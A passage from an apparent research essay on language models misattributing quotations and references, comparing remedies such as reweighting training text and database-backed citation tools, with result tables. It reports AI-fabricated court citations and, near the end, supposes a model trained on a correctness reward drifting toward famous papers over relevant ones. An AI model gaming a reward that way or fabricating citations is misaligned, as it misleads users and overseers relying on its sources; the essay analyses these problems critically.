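Source-aware training gives a model something like the label that human memories lack. The model still has to recall a document's identifier from its weights, so it can name the wrong document, but a reader can open that document and check. Many facts also appear in thousands of documents, and the one the model names may not be the original. If the model learned from a quotation website that Einstein came up with the line about insanity, it could correctly identify the website and still credit the wrong person.

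### When a model is confidently wrong

Abstention training doesn't prevent this kind of error, because it only discourages low-confidence answers. Suppose 90% of the relevant pages wrongly credit Einstein and the model's confidence matches that proportion. It will name Einstein even if the penalty for errors is high enough to require 75% confidence. A 95% threshold would prevent this, but it would also suppress every correct answer with only 90% confidence.

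The training could make the error worse if developers took the answer key from a collection that credits Einstein, because they would then reward the model for repeating the mistake.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that post-training reduces some errors that models learn from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Such errors are easiest to reduce when people already know about the misconception and can write good examples. Post-training is less likely to help with a minor saying whose origin nobody has investigated.

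Developers could also change the training text. Suppose 80 pages credit the wrong person and 20 credit the right one. Deleting half of the false pages still leaves twice as many false credits as true ones, and developers would have to delete 60 of the 80 just to make the numbers equal. Alternatively, they could leave all the pages in and give the correct ones more weight. If F pages are false, T are true, and each true page counts w times, the false version's share is:

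F/(F + wT)

With these numbers, a weight of 4 makes the two versions equal, and a weight of 10 reduces the false version's share to 29%.

Developers usually don't know which pages are right, so they would have to give more weight to certain kinds of source, such as dated scans, scholarly editions and publishers' records. This would help with sayings whose true author appears in those sources, but not with sayings that appear only on quotation websites. It could also reinforce errors in the publishers' records.

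Deleting false pages automatically is also risky, because a filter that searched for Einstein's name and the line about insanity would remove the debunking articles too. Adding more debunking articles might work better, but models can learn the style of a debunking without its facts, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did with the line from *The Hours*.

Nobody appears to have tested reweighting on misattributed quotations. Researchers could correct the credits for half of a set of sayings, continue training an open model on the corrected text, and then ask it about the whole set. The uncorrected half would show whether the model had learned the right names or had only become more reluctant to name anybody.

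### Having a program write the reference

Publishers and libraries already keep records of who wrote most papers, so a model doesn't need to recall their names. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, describes a system that connects a chatbot to DBLP, a database of more than 6 million computer-science publications:

1. The user writes a rough citation, such as "Devlin paper from 2018".
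2. The model searches DBLP and chooses one of the results.
3. It passes that result's DBLP key, a short identifier, to a program.
4. The program downloads the record and saves it to a file without sending it back through the model.

Szeider tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 deliberately vague citations and repeated the experiment three times. For comparison, the model also wrote references from a web search alone, and from DBLP's search results without the program.

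| Result | Web search, model writes | DBLP search, model writes | DBLP search, program writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details or abbreviated names | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Incomplete author list | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Together, the first four rows show that the model found the right paper 51% of the time with a web search and about 83% with DBLP, whether the model or the program wrote the reference. Searching DBLP helped the model find the paper, and having the program write the reference prevented the omission of details such as page numbers.

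With only a web search, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, such as "Manal Abu Hammad" for "Ma'mon Abu Hammad". It never did this, or left out a co-author, when it wrote references from DBLP results. For author names, most of the benefit in this test therefore came from having a good record to copy. Having the program write the reference is still safer, because the model's error rate could still be about 1% even though it made no such errors in 312 attempts.

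The model still chose the wrong paper about 16% of the time. These errors are harder to notice than a garbled reference because the authors, title and year all match a real record. Szeider attributes them to vague requests such as "Chaki ieee25", which can fit several papers, and suggests having the model ask the user which one they mean. Scoring that penalises wrong answers could encourage the model to ask, if it doesn't count a question as a failure.

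If a program writes only the reference list, the model can still name the wrong people in the text. It could write that Kingma and Welling introduced *Adam* and attach the correct reference, to Kingma and Ba. To prevent this, the program should also insert the names in the sentence, as some citation commands in the typesetting system LaTeX do.

### Correcting a reference after writing it

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a different approach with clibib, a tool that retrieves records through a service run by the makers of Zotero. In the one-stage version, the model searches the web, looks up the paper with clibib and writes the reference. In the two-stage version, the model writes a reference as usual, a program looks up the record, and the model uses the record to revise the reference.

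| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details, one-stage (two models) | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Correct details, two-stage (three models) | 83.6% | 91.5% |
| Completely correct references, two-stage | 50.9% | 78.3% |

The one-stage version also introduced errors into 4.8% of the previously correct details, compared with 0.8% for the two-stage version. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating searching from revising is better. This is plausible, since comparing two entries is a simpler task, but the two-stage version also had an unfair advantage. Its program looked up each paper using the web address or DOI in the test data, whereas in the one-stage version the model had to find the paper itself.

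That advantage probably explains much of the improvement in correcting details that the model had taken from a different paper. GPT-5 corrected 15.1% of them in the one-stage version and 57.1% in the two-stage version. In real use nobody would supply the right DOI in advance, so the second figure is probably too high.

The results may also favour clibib because Rao and Callison-Burch used it to compile many of the correct answers. They checked the answers against other databases where they could, but the score still partly measures whether the models agree with clibib.

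The test is also weak evidence of whether clibib corrects misattribution. Author-name accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points in the one-stage version, but the main score checks only the first author's surname, which the request already included. Even with the right DOI, the two-stage version fully corrected only 2 of the 14 references in which at least three details came from another paper.

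### Do better references lead to better quotations?

A model that learns to look up references can still misattribute a quotation or credit the wrong person with an idea. Sayings have no database like DBLP, and a sentence such as "this idea goes back to Salton" may not have a reference. Training could improve these cases only if the model learned to be cautious whenever it credits someone.

The evidence is mixed on whether learning to detect one kind of error helps a model detect others. Damani and colleagues' method also made stated confidence more accurate on kinds of questions not used in training. Ferrando and colleagues found a signal for unfamiliar names that worked for athletes, films and songs. But Chen and colleagues' probes for wrong authors hardly worked for wrong years, even within the same reference. A model might therefore learn to recognise unfamiliar people without learning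 to recognise when it has linked a familiar person to the wrong quotation.

Models also have to learn when a statement needs a source. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. People chose sentences containing someone's name 51.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose them 51.2% of the time, but Llama 70B chose them 41.3% of the time.

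Ando and Harada then trained five models on about half of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Agreement with people rose by 11.8% for the smallest Llama model and 9.7% for Mistral Large, but fell by 1.6% for Llama 70B. Training on people's preferences therefore doesn't reliably improve even the behaviour it targets, and a model that cites when people would can still cite the wrong source.

Legal documents show why references and quotations need separate tests. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations were penalized more than $110,000. A search of a legal database would have exposed the nonexistent cases. If the fabricated quotations had been attached to real cases, someone would have had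 to read those cases to discover that the quotations were false.

To measure the carry-over directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on references and another on unrelated factual questions, with the same penalty for errors. They could then test both on who said a quotation and who first proposed an idea. If both copies improved equally, they would have learned general caution. If the copy trained on references improved more, it would have learned something specific to giving credit.

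### Would models cite only famous works?

Developers could use a checking tool to reward a model for every reference that matches a real record. But models cite well-known works more accurately, so they could get more reward by citing those works even when a lesser-known one was more relevant.

Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest how large this incentive is. With search on, 60.3% of GPT-5's references to popular papers were completely correct, compared with 23.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. If a completely correct reference earned 1 point and any other lost 1, references to popular papers would earn about 0.2 points on average, while references to recent ones would lose about 0.5. Training on this reward alone would push the model towards older, popular papers.

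The checking tool could add to the problem. When models looked up real papers with clibib, it failed to find a record for 14.7% of lookups for recent papers, 10.6% for popular papers and 9.2% for little-cited older papers. The difference between subjects was larger, with failure rates of 18.2% for AI and 2.8% for quantum computing. The tool therefore puts recent papers and certain subjects at a disadvantage, rather than obscure papers in general.

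A reference can also be real but badly chosen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a criticism of Mythos 5.2 for "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance", from an evaluation of how well the model helped experts with biology tasks. This doesn't show that a reward for real references caused the problem, but such a reward wouldn't correct it.

A better reward would also depend on whether the work supports the sentence and whether its authors deserve the credit. For some training questions, developers could ask for the paper that first reported a result and mark a famous review of it as wrong. When a lookup fails, they could treat the citation as unknown instead of false. It would also help to have a program copy the reference from the paper's record, since this is equally easy for famous and obscure papers once the model has found them.

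Developers could check whether training had narrowed a model's choice of sources by having it cite works on the same topics before and after. If the works it cited afterwards were older or had many more citations, the model might be making fewer errors simply by avoiding lesser-known authors.
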